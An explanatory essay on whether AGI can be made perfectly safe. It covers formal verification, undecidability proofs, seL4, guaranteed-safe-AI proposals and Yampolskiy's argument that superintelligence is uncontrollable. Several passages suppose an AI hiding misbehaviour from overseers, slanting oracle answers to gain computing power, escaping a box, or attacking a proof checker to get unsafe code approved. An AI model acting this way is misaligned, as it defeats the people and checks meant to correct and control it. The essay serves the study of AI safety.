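# Whether perfect AGI safety is impossible, and what follows if it is

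## What Sotala and Yampolskiy said about guaranteeing safety

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that performs at or above human level across a wide range of domains, including ones new to it. Many researchers think that an AGI could do damage on a global scale even if its builders meant no harm, and some of them work on ways to prevent this. One objection to their work is that nobody can make an AGI perfectly safe. Some people who accept this objection conclude that researchers should lower the risk as far as they can, while others conclude that nobody should build the most capable systems at all.

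Perfect safety means a zero chance that a system ever causes a catastrophe. Partial safety means a lower but non-zero chance, or protection that holds only for some systems or for some time. Formal verification comes closest to guaranteeing perfect safety. It uses mathematical proof to show that a model of a system satisfies a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For a lift, the specification might be that the doors never open between floors. A proof would cover every sequence of button presses, including those that testers never try. But the proof applies only to the model, which may leave out faults in the real lift, such as a relay that sticks.

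Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, discussed whether safety can be guaranteed as part of a long survey of proposals for dealing with AGI. Kaj Sotala was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. MIRI issued the survey as a technical report in 2013, *Physica Scripta* published the journal version in 2015, and a revised version appeared as a book chapter in 2017. Sotala (2013), in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, announced the technical report with an abstract that sorts the proposals into action by society, external constraints on an AGI's behaviour, and designs that would make an AGI safe from the inside. Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser, in *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, had described an earlier version as a survey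 rather than "a very strongly argumentative paper". In the journal version, Sotala and Yampolskiy give their own opinions mostly in short passages headed "our view".

Sotala and Yampolskiy define a "safe AGI" as one that respects human values, or some idealised version of them. They have in mind basic values that nearly everyone shares, so an AGI that destroyed humanity or forcibly reprogrammed people's brains would not qualify. The definition describes how a safe AGI behaves but doesn't specify how sure anyone must be that it will behave that way. They add that most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, must be safe, or something must stop the rest from doing considerable harm.

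The journal version has no section on the objection that perfect safety is impossible, and Sotala and Yampolskiy's answer is spread across several places. Their section on "do nothing" proposals covers people who think AGI is too distant to matter, people who see little risk in it, and people who would not mind if machines replaced humanity. The closest claim to the objection in that section is that very little effective work is possible "at this stage", which concerns timing. The authors reply that promising lines of research already exist. Early work might also show that whole classes of AGI design are unsafe before anyone has invested heavily in them.

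Sotala and Yampolskiy come closer to the objection when they discuss the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thought that strategies to guarantee safe AGI might be infeasible for the time being. Kurzweil advised fostering good values in society and hoping that AGIs would come to reflect them. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that some AGIs may never adopt benevolent values, whatever their surroundings. Society would then need a way to keep those AGIs in line, and because humans could not control very powerful systems unaided, they would need trustworthy AGIs to help. Kurzweil's proposal would therefore still require building an AGI that people can trust.

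### Why the authors wanted a guarantee

The demand for something as strong as a proof comes from two claims about human values. The first is that they are complex, so every moral theory proposed so far leaves something out. A machine with the goal of satisfying as many human preferences as possible might alter people's brains to give them desires that are easy to satisfy. The second claim, which Sotala and Yampolskiy take from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that value is fragile: an AGI could have most human values right and still produce an unacceptable world. In Yudkowsky's example, an AGI that lacks only the value of novelty might fill the solar system with minds that live through one excellent experience over and over.

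If both claims hold, a small error in an AGI's goals may be as bad as a large one, and an AGI that rewrites its own code has many chances to introduce small errors. If each rewrite has an independent probability *p* of corrupting the goals, the probability that they survive *n* rewrites is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in a million, the goals have about a 37 percent chance of surviving a million rewrites and about a 0.005 percent chance of surviving ten million. Better testing lowers *p*, but for any fixed *p* above zero, the goals will eventually be lost if the rewriting continues.

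Proof is attractive because its reliability does not decline in this way. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), a short essay by Luke Muehlhauser, quotes a 2005 comment in which Yudkowsky makes this point. If an axiomatic system is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps in it is as reliable as a proof of ten, since the steps are not independent sources of failure. The remaining risk is in the axioms and the specification, where one mistake would compromise every rewrite.

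How much this matters depends on fragility. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue only that if the two claims hold, safe AGI requires the ability to verify that changes do not alter its goals. They also mention that preserving a small core of values might be enough, though they find it unclear what belongs in the core. Their definition of safety, with its short list of outcomes that nearly everyone would reject, fits that possibility better than it fits the solar system of identical pleasures. An AGI that reliably avoided those outcomes could drift in other respects without causing a catastrophe, and partial safety would then be worth much more.

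### Proofs, and what cryptographers learned about them

The survey's section on formal verification describes several designs. In Yudkowsky's, an AGI would have to prove, before each change to itself, that the change preserves both its existing goals and the rule "verify before modifying". Without the second proof, a single permitted change could remove the safeguard. The computer scientist Diana Spears looked for learning operations that provably keep a system within constraints set in advance, so that it can learn new behaviour without being checked again each time. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed starting with very limited AGIs, proven to stay within their limits, and using them to help design more capable ones.

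Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine consists entirely of such machinery. Its solver pursues the machine's goals, while its searcher holds a set of axioms that completely describe the machine and looks for improvements. The searcher may rewrite any part of the machine, including itself, once it has formally proved that the rewrite will further the machine's goals. Ben Goertzel's GOLEM (goal-oriented learning meta-architecture), a wrapper for other AGI systems, has a weaker requirement. It makes only changes that it predicts will serve the system's original goal better. Goertzel expected such a system to be steadfast, meaning that it either keeps pursuing its original goals or stops acting.

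A design that keeps an AI's goals stable is only as good as those goals. A Gödel machine with a badly chosen goal would prove, correctly, that each rewrite made it better at pursuing that goal. These designs address goal drift, but somebody still has to write down the right goal in a form that a proof can use, which Sotala and Yampolskiy call "a challenging task".

Sotala and Yampolskiy support their doubts with an example from cryptography. Cryptographers have proved many communications protocols secure, and attackers have later broken implementations of them. The proofs were correct, but their assumptions did not match how the protocols worked in practice. They infer that a useful proof about an AGI would need good models of both the hardware and the software.

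Muehlhauser's essay gives an example of how such a mismatch arises. In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme in which the sender squares the message and keeps the remainder after division by a large number *n*, the product of two secret primes. Reading the message means finding a square root modulo *n*. Rabin proved that anyone who can do this efficiently can also factor *n*, a problem believed to be hard, though nobody had proved it. In the proof, you pick a random number *r*, square it, and give the result to the supposed code-breaking method, which returns some square root *s*. About half the time *s* is neither *r* nor −*r*, and then the greatest common divisor of *r* − *s* and *n* is one of the secret primes. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker who can trick the legitimate user into decrypting chosen numbers can get the square roots from the user, then follow the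 steps of Rabin's proof to find the key. Rabin's theorem was true, but it applied only to attackers who listen to messages without getting the user to decrypt anything for them.

Other failures came from further outside the mathematics. Attackers have exploited the error messages a system returns after a failed attack, or the power a computer draws while it encrypts. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a hardware example called rowhammer. One might prove from a computer's circuit diagram that a program cannot alter a certain memory cell. But the program can rapidly change the cells on either side, which disturbs the protected cell electromagnetically and alters it without writing to it.

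Sotala and Yampolskiy write that checking whether a change to an AGI's code preserves its goal of respecting human values "might even prove impossible", because the task is far more open-ended than checking a protocol. They do not appeal to undecidability, the fact that for some yes-or-no questions about programs, no single algorithm answers correctly for every program. They still think formal verification "should at least be attempted", because they consider it the only way to achieve high confidence that a system is safe.

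This argument is reasonable as long as impossibility has not been established. It depends more on the word "only", which Sotala and Yampolskiy do not defend in that passage. Airlines trust aircraft because of testing, redundancy and long experience as well as analysis. Elsewhere in the survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy give a reason to think this would not be enough for AGI, which is that a system that behaves correctly in tests may behave very differently in situations unlike the tests. That is a good reason to distrust testing alone, but it does not show that proof is the only alternative.

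Muehlhauser's October 2013 essay was also a reply to a misreading of MIRI's aims. MIRI used the name "Friendly AI" for AGI that would benefit humans, and critics thought its researchers were promising a "provably friendly" machine. Muehlhauser wrote that no proof gives a 100 percent guarantee. Nobody can be certain that the specification captures everything people care about or that a long proof is free of errors. For example, a four-page security proof for a digital signature scheme, published in 2007, contained an error, and in 2009 other researchers showed that the scheme was easy to break. Checking a proof by computer would reduce the risk of a faulty step but would not fix an incomplete specification. Muehlhauser thought friendliness was harder to specify than security because specifying it takes "a heavy dose of philosophy".

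On this account, proofs offer more confidence than anyone could have without them. Muehlhauser did not think that MIRI would need to verify an entire AGI; perhaps only the top layer of control in an early system would have to be open to proof. The essay's slogan is less measured, claiming that a Friendly AI "might work" with a proof and "definitely won't work" without one. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to value proof, but none shows that every unproved AGI must fail.

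### The case for partial measures

Sotala and Yampolskiy did not want safety work to wait for verification. Of the weaker tools, they discuss confinement, or "AI boxing", at greatest length. This means running an AGI in an environment from which it cannot communicate without permission. Yampolskiy had proposed limiting the conversation to "safe questions", those that a human could eventually answer without a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field). For example, a cancer researcher with two candidate treatments might ask which one to try first. Other writers suggested mixing in test questions with known answers, or leaving tempting resources that the AGI is forbidden to touch and watching whether it touches them. No such box can keep all information in, because, as the philosopher David Chalmers pointed out, people have to observe the system for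 it to be useful, and observing it lets some information out.

Sotala and Yampolskiy still recommend confinement as "a first line of defense", because a project that arrives at AGI unexpectedly will probably not have invested much in security, and its AGI may be limited enough in intelligence for a box to hold it. Such a team would be more likely to adopt free, ready-made confinement software than an elaborate safety programme, so Sotala and Yampolskiy care about the software's price and ease of use as well as its strength.

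They make a similar case for an Oracle AI, an AGI that only answers questions. It could serve as a stepping stone towards safe AGIs that act freely, though even an oracle might slant its answers to get more computing power. "Motivational weaknesses" would make an AGI easier to control without improving its values. For example, an AGI might care little about the distant future, or have goals so easy to satisfy that it gains almost nothing by seizing resources. In one version, the AGI receives a near-maximal reward as long as humans keep sending a signal, which they can cut off if they suspect misbehaviour. Sotala and Yampolskiy note in a footnote that this also gives the AGI a motive to hide misbehaviour.

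Sotala and Yampolskiy use the asteroid comparison in a separate argument, their reply to people who think AGI is too remote to study. Under some models, an impact that threatens civilisation could happen as often as once every hundred thousand years, which means a chance of less than 0.1 percent in the next century. Many models put the interval at five hundred thousand years or longer, which lowers the chance to at most about 0.02 percent. People generally agree that preventing impacts is still worth studying, and Sotala and Yampolskiy consider AGI considerably more likely to arrive within the century than such an impact.

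The asteroid comparison applies only partly to the impossibility objection. Roughly, the value of a precaution is the probability of the disaster, times the fraction of that probability the precaution removes, times the size of the loss. Asteroids show that a precaution can have considerable value even when the disaster is improbable, if the loss would be enormous. The impossibility objection concerns the second factor, how much of the risk a precaution removes. A precaution that removes a tenth of the risk can still be well worth having, so the lack of a perfect one doesn't show that precautions are useless. But a precaution with no effect is worthless however large the loss, so the question to settle is whether confinement and the other precautions would have any effect on the systems that matter most.

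Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledge a consensus that external constraints may gain time with less advanced AGIs but are "useless against truly superintelligent ones". They also worry that confinement could give researchers a "false sense of security". A team that ran an elementary confinement protocol might believe it had done its duty and take fewer precautions than it would have taken without one. This risk makes them cautious about their own recommendation, especially because confinement is much less reliable for an AGI that wasn't designed for it.

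These measures, such as boxing an AGI, also do nothing to stop another team from building an unsafe one, and competition gives every team a reason to loosen its own controls. Sotala and Yampolskiy use the example of financial trading, where algorithms already act too fast for a person to approve each decision, and a firm that insisted on approval would lose to its rivals. Competition would soon lead a firm in such a market to let its oracle act without approval.

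The time gained this way is useful if researchers can do something with it. The survey distinguishes a soft takeoff, in which AGIs outgrow humans slowly enough for people to keep correcting them, from a hard takeoff, in which an AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less. A box that works only on weaker systems could protect several rounds of research in a soft takeoff, but might protect none in a hard one.

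Sotala and Yampolskiy treat confinement, oracles and motivational weaknesses as medium-term measures, and write that in the long run people will need "the ability to guarantee the safety of freely acting AGIs". They consider value learning, in which an AGI infers what people want and acts on it, the most reliable approach if anyone can make it work, with formal verification as a very important aid. But they say that verification might prove impossible, and that value extrapolation, the most ambitious form of value learning, may also be impossible to formalise properly. They do not regard giving up AGI as viable either, so their programme has no long-term solution if safety cannot be guaranteed.

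The tension eases if "guarantee" is read loosely. The section on verification refers to high confidence, which is all Muehlhauser thought a proof could supply. On this reading, the long-run goal is a very low risk, which the impossibility of perfect safety does not rule out. On a strict reading, Sotala and Yampolskiy want a guarantee that they suspect is impossible. They do not choose between the readings in the survey. Yampolskiy later argued that humans cannot remain safely in control of a superintelligence, and was also more pessimistic about partial measures, thinking it likely that partial control is "insufficient in most cases".

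## Whether an AGI can be proved safe

Sotala and Yampolskiy suspected, but did not prove, that nobody could verify an AGI's goals. Other researchers have looked for a proof in computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can and cannot work out. Its best-known problem, the halting problem, is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

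Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt or run forever. Suppose a perfect halting checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker outputs "halts", and stops if the checker outputs "runs forever". The checker would be wrong either way, so a perfect one cannot exist.

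In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem is that any property of a program's behaviour is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do. So no checker can decide, for every program, whether it ever prints the letter X or whether it ever causes harm. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than a hundred lines, which a checker can answer by counting them.

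### What undecidability rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this mathematics to safety in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They imagine a function Harm(*R*, *D*) that returns "true" exactly when running program *R* on input *D* would harm humans. To show that nobody can write it, they construct a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program *T* and input *I* and runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't harm anyone. If that run finishes, HaltHarm then carries out a harmful action. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when *T* halts on *I*, so anyone who had Harm could use it to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

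The proof is correct, and it holds even if everyone agrees on what counts as harm. But it applies only to a checker that gives the right answer for every program, including harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment just as strictly, requiring a control strategy to stop the machine when it would do harm and let it act otherwise. The proof does not rule out a checker that may reject harmless programs, such as one that approves a program only if it comes with a valid proof of harmlessness. Alfonseca and colleagues write that people will have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", but their theorem allows all of those errors to be rejections of harmless programs.

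The theorem also leaves open whether someone can prove a particular program safe. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate this with "busy beavers". A Turing machine is a very simple abstract computer, and among all Turing machines with *n* internal states, a busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols before halting. Even tiny machines can be hard to analyse. One with five states, found in 1989, runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts. No algorithm can identify busy beavers for every *n*. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that someone could still settle the question for a given *n*, but the methods must become more complex without limit as *n* grows.

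They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think a superintelligence would fall outside any such class because its programmers would use a general-purpose language, it could simulate any other program, and its input would be the state of the world. These features make verification harder but not impossible. Programmers have verified software written in general-purpose languages, including the operating-system kernel discussed below. If a computer can simulate any program but its only output is a lamp, one can still prove that it will never do anything except switch the lamp on and off. HaltHarm is impossible to check in general because its designers made a harmful action depend on an arbitrary computation. A superintelligence with wide powers to act might resemble HaltHarm more than the lamp, which is a good reason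 not to build one first and try to verify it afterwards.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, draw the same lesson. They propose building AIs only from operations already proved to have the desired property, combined in ways that preserve it. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of fixed length, so it always halts. In principle, one could run it on every possible input and pass each output to a "judge", a function that returns "true" if the output is acceptable. But an input of *L* bits has 2^*L* possible values, so testing every 1,000-bit input (about 125 characters of text) would take roughly 10^301 tests. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. The judge checks each output as the network produces it, and the system replaces any rejected output with an acceptable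 dummy.

The filter works whatever the network computes, but running the judge takes extra computation, and the dummy outputs make the system less useful. The guarantee also covers only a single run of the network. An agent that runs a network in a loop may never halt, and so may never produce a final output to judge. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps, so their solution applies only to systems built to halt. Somebody also has to write the judge, which would have to detect harm that builds up over many outputs that each look acceptable. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a system will halt makes its alignment checkable but does not make it aligned.

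Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a conclusion that sounds stronger, which is that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. The result depends on their definitions:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. For every instance of a task, it either answers correctly or abstains.
- *Trust* is the assumption that the system is safe.
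- A system is an *AGI* if, for every task instance for which a human has a provably correct solution, the system can also solve that instance with some non-zero probability.

Their proof adapts Turing's. Let *A* be an AI that examines programs and outputs "well-behaved" (the program halts on every input), "not well-behaved" or "don't know". Let *G* be a program that runs *A* on *G*'s own code, loops forever if *A* outputs "well-behaved", and otherwise stops at once. If *A* output "well-behaved", *G* would loop and the output would be false. A safe *A* therefore never gives that output, so *G* always stops and is well-behaved. Anyone who trusts *A* can follow this reasoning and prove that *G* is well-behaved, but *A* cannot give the same answer without making it false. Humans can solve a problem that *A* cannot, so *A* is not an AGI. This simple version assumes that *A* always halts and involves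 no randomness, but the full proof needs neither assumption.

The theorem does not show that an AGI must be dangerous. A system could be "safe" in this sense and still help someone build a weapon, as long as everything it told them was true. In a revised version, Panigrahy and Sharan replaced "safety" with "accuracy" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which describes the result better. The revision adds a theorem about checking whether programs enter "harmful" states, but that theorem assumes the AI itself never enters such a state. It therefore limits what a harmless AI can verify about programs and leaves open whether someone can build a harmless AGI.

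Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result is worst-case and that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also show that training *A* to handle *G* doesn't remove the limit, because it produces a new system for which someone can write a new *G*. Letting *A* give probabilities that are accurate only to within 0.25 doesn't help either. If *A* always halts, some program still provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but *A* always abstains on it. No AI can infallibly verify everything that people can verify, but engineers who can choose which programs to run don't need one that can.

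### Who checks the checker

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argued that even a proof leaves doubt, because the person or program that checks it may be faulty. That checker needs a second checker, which may also be faulty, and so on without end. In practice the chain usually ends with a human, whose reasoning nobody knows how to verify. Yampolskiy inferred that confidence in any proof can only be probabilistic, and that AI is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe".

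The premise is right, but by this standard nobody has ever verified anything, including that 17 is a prime number. Yampolskiy also writes that probabilistic verification should be able to give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". If a checker accepts a flawed proof one time in a thousand, three such checkers that fail independently will all accept it only one time in a billion. Checkers can also be very simple. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions one for the formal language MetaMath that has only 300 lines of Python, few enough for many people to inspect every line.

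The calculation fails if the checkers share a weakness, such as a fault in the processor they all run on. A superintelligence that wrote the proof might also look for such a weakness to get an unsafe program approved. Yampolskiy lists as an open question whether a proof could contain an attack on its own verifier. The regress leaves too little doubt to affect anyone's decision when engineers write a proof about a bridge. But if the proof's author may be an adversary, the regress is a practical reason to use several simple checkers, written by different people and running on different hardware.

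Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* gives a related argument based on Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove that everything it proves is true. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good, and wants to build a more powerful successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it would have to show that the successor's proofs are reliable, which it cannot do in general. This is an obstacle for designs like Yudkowsky's, in which an AGI must verify each change to itself. The obstacle is to blanket trust in the successor's reasoning, though, and the AI or a human might still prove a specific limit on what the successor does, such as that it never acts without a separate checker's approval.

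### What a correct proof leaves open

Even a correct proof can leave three gaps. The specification may omit something people care about, the model may misdescribe the hardware or the world, and the program that checked the proof may contain an error.

The seL4 kernel shows how large each gap is in practice. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls other programs' access to memory and devices. In 2009 seL4's developers finished a computer-checked proof that its C code, about 8,700 lines at the time, does what its specification describes. They have since proved other properties. seL4's *Fact Sheet* reports 1.3 million lines of proof and no violation of a verified property since 2009. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, said that designing, writing and verifying it took about 25 person-years, and estimated that doing it again would take less than ten.

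The developers of the seL4 kernel warn that formal proofs establish what someone has stated, "not necessarily what you mean or what you want". Their specification includes integrity (no program can change data without permission) and confidentiality (no program can obtain information without permission). But if a user gives an AI permission to send email, even a perfectly correct kernel will let it send a blackmail threat. The gap between what is specified and what people want is much wider for an AGI, because nobody knows how to state "respects human values" formally.

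For the model gap, the seL4 developers list their assumptions. According to *What the Proofs Assume*, these include that the hardware works and that about 340 lines of low-level assembly code for ARM processors are correct. The seL4 website also lists assumptions about the code that starts the machine, the interface to the hardware, and direct memory access, which lets devices read and write memory without going through the processor. The rowhammer attack on memory cells, for example, violates the hardware assumption. Further work can shorten the list. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine code, made no mistakes, and Trustworthy Systems later removed this assumption by extending the proof to the machine code.

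The gap left by the proof checker is the smallest of the three. The developers checked their proofs with Isabelle/HOL, a widely used general-purpose proof assistant, and an error in it would do damage only if it coincided with a mistake in the kernel.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this kind of proof to AGI. They build on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. Each program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but checking one is quick. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the program and the proof, as long as humans kept control of the specification and the checker. Special hardware would run only programs with valid proofs. This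 avoids the problem that Alfonseca and colleagues identified, because the hardware doesn't have to classify every program correctly.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that people will generally deploy ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose workings look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI tools would then convert what the networks had learned into code. The plan depends heavily on this conversion, but Tegmark and Omohundro concede that a system able to convert all of its own knowledge might already have to be an AGI, which some researchers think would be too late. They hope that separate tools for examining networks will do the conversion instead.

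They also argue that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI. If a safety property has no proof, they reason, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful adversary may find that way. This is correct in principle for a computer with finitely many states, since one could check every state. But a proof may exist that nobody has found, so a system can be safe even if nobody has proved it safe.

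*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a broader programme. A guaranteed safe system has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. One of the paper's examples is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model would relate molecular structures to disease, its specification would set a limit on the risk of harmful use, and its verifier would have to show that an order stays below that limit before anyone made the DNA.

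The aim is a quantified guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm, which need not be zero. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. They grade verification from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for humans to read and check. Automated searches for inputs that make a system misbehave start at level 4. Strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where testers at least know how much they have left untested. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) found that no existing technique gave quantitative guarantees for advanced general-purpose AI.

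Any such guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps will be safe with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*, a bound that shrinks as *n* grows. Sotala and Yampolskiy had hoped that proof would prevent this kind of decay in an AGI's goals, but errors in the world model reintroduce it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving systems for limited periods and watching for signs that the model is wrong, with a backup system ready to take over.

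Critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough to prove an AGI safe. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy quotes Goertzel, the designer of GOLEM, who pointed out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove a buildable AGI would keep its original goal, even given reasonable assumptions about its environment. Yampolskiy's 2016 paper quotes a more practical objection from Sanjit Seshia, who later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and Dorsa Sadigh. Designers may not even be able to list the features of the environment that matter, and a model that allows for every uncertainty may produce so many false alarms that verification is useless.

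Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. The resulting guarantee may be too weak to use, especially where people are involved. They doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to an AGI. Instead, they suggest listing a range of things each person might do and requiring safety in every case. But if that range includes misusing whatever advice the person receives, an AI adviser could never meet this requirement.

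They also argue that an AI capable of endangering humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate enough world models must be possible. But an AI needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof must rule out every route to harm, and humans may be unable to read the AI's own model. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still be false.

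The case for guaranteed safety is strongest when the relevant part of the world is a single device. Both papers recommend early work on such devices, including computers that nobody can log in to without valid credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area.

Progress in automated proof has made this work much more practical. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro cited a system that had proved 82.6 percent of MetaMath theorems, but they had no AI that could verify complex code by itself. By late 2026 AI systems were writing long, computer-checked proofs, including some of famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. Such systems could greatly reduce the labour that a project like seL4 requires. They mainly narrow the checker gap, because an AI can prove the same result in several formal languages, each with its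 own checker, and can help verify the checkers.

AI-written proofs narrow the model gap only where the thing being modelled is code or a circuit design. They could cover seL4's assembly code, for example, but they cannot establish that a factory made a chip correctly or that people will react as a model predicts. They help least with the specification gap. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to suggest specifications and find cases where two candidates differ, but people would still have to decide which one describes what they want.

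## Yampolskiy's argument that superintelligence cannot be controlled

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of the 2020 preprint *On Controllability of AI*, argues that nobody could keep the power to correct a superintelligence or switch it off. With that power, people might be able to rely on an AGI even without a proof that it is safe. The article defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully control simple AI, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

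### Four kinds of control

Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Yampolskiy uses this example to distinguish four kinds of control:

- Under *explicit control*, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under *implicit control*, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder.
- Under *aligned control*, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
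- Under *delegated control*, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at a gym because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Explicit control gives the passenger the most authority but the least protection from a bad order. Under delegated control, the car makes all the decisions, which may protect the passenger from their own bad ones. Yampolskiy concludes in *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a short popular version of the argument published in Daily Philosophy, that humanity can be "protected or respected, but not both".

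The car example suggests a less severe trade-off than this. When the car waits for the hard shoulder, the passenger loses a few seconds but is much safer, and the car still stops because the passenger asked it to. The passenger gives up most of their authority only in the last step, when the car starts acting without orders.

The main argument runs as follows:

1. To solve the control problem, people must be certain both of staying safe and of staying in control.
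2. Any control over a superintelligence is explicit, implicit, aligned or delegated.
3. Explicit control cannot guarantee both, because some orders are harmful and no system can obey every order.
4. Delegated control guarantees neither, because the AI makes the decisions and its values differ from people's.
5. Implicit and aligned control are compromises between these extremes, and also guarantee neither.
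6. Therefore, nobody can solve the control problem.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise sets a very high standard for control. Yampolskiy writes that complete control would include being able to set an AI's IQ to a chosen range, such as 160 to 170, or to remove its ability to remember faces. People don't need that much control to avoid a catastrophe. They might need only to stop the AI reliably or keep it away from certain equipment.

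### The order "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy adapts the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is false", to argue that explicit control is impossible. An AI that must carry out every order exactly could be told, "Disobey!" If it does as the order requires, it disobeys, and if it ignores the order, it also disobeys. No AI can therefore obey every possible order.

This is correct, but failing to obey this particular order harms nobody. A pocket calculator displays an error message when asked to divide by zero, and an AI could reject contradictory orders in the same way. Alternatively, its designers could limit the orders it accepts, as a lift's buttons limit what passengers can request. The paradox leaves open whether people can keep an agent from causing a catastrophe, because that would only require it to obey certain orders, such as "stop", which involve no contradiction.

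In their 2021 survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, the computer scientist Mario Brcic and Yampolskiy are also cautious about this proof, rating it as less than rigorous and as valid "under degenerate conditions". They point out that it applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human, and even to a person's attempts at self-control. People are uncontrollable in this sense, yet employers and armies manage to direct them. Brcic and Yampolskiy add that the proof covers only explicit control and that the other three kinds need more research. The 2022 article nevertheless claims to cover all four.

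Harmful orders are a more serious problem than contradictory ones. If any user can direct a superintelligence, a malicious user can make it do harm. Yampolskiy argues that an AI able to refuse malicious people would also take control away from everyone else. But its refusals could be narrow, like those of a car that won't drive into a crowd but otherwise goes where its owner chooses.

Karl von Wendt and Remmelt Ellen posted a summary of the article on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. One commenter agreed that controlling a superintelligence is a severe problem, but objected that the summary discussed two extremes and dismissed such intermediate cases in a sentence, without showing that none of them could work. The 2022 article itself describes an intermediate option that might work. People could give up some of an AI's capability in return for some control, and the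 resulting system "can still be very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". This is consistent with the main argument, because a limited risk is not zero, but it means the argument rules out much less than its conclusion suggests.

### An AI that people would not need to control

Yampolskiy argues against delegated control mainly by criticising Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition". Under this proposal, an AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Yampolskiy calls today's humanity H0 and its idealised successor H10000000. He objects that the AI would serve H10000000, whose wishes might be alien or even fatal to people alive now. It might conclude, for example, that nobody should have children. Yampolskiy also argues more generally that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from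 people, because an adviser with the same values would not be very useful.

The general claim is mistaken. A doctor and a patient can both want the patient to recover, and the doctor is useful because he or she knows which drug to prescribe. A superintelligence could likewise want what people already want and be better at achieving it. The worry about H10000000 is more serious, but it is a reason not to extrapolate people's values so far.

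If a superintelligence did share human values, people might be safe without controlling it. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who accept that controlling a far more intelligent system may be nearly impossible if it is trying to escape. But they point out that designers choose the system's goals, and that its intelligence is no threat if it only tries to help people achieve their own goals. One of Yampolskiy's own examples supports them. Babies don't control their parents, but they are much better off with parents than without.

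Yampolskiy concedes in the 2022 article that losing control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk". He still considers it a serious loss, because people would have a guardian but would no longer be free. Many people would agree, but even if people cannot avoid losing control, it doesn't follow that they cannot avoid extinction.

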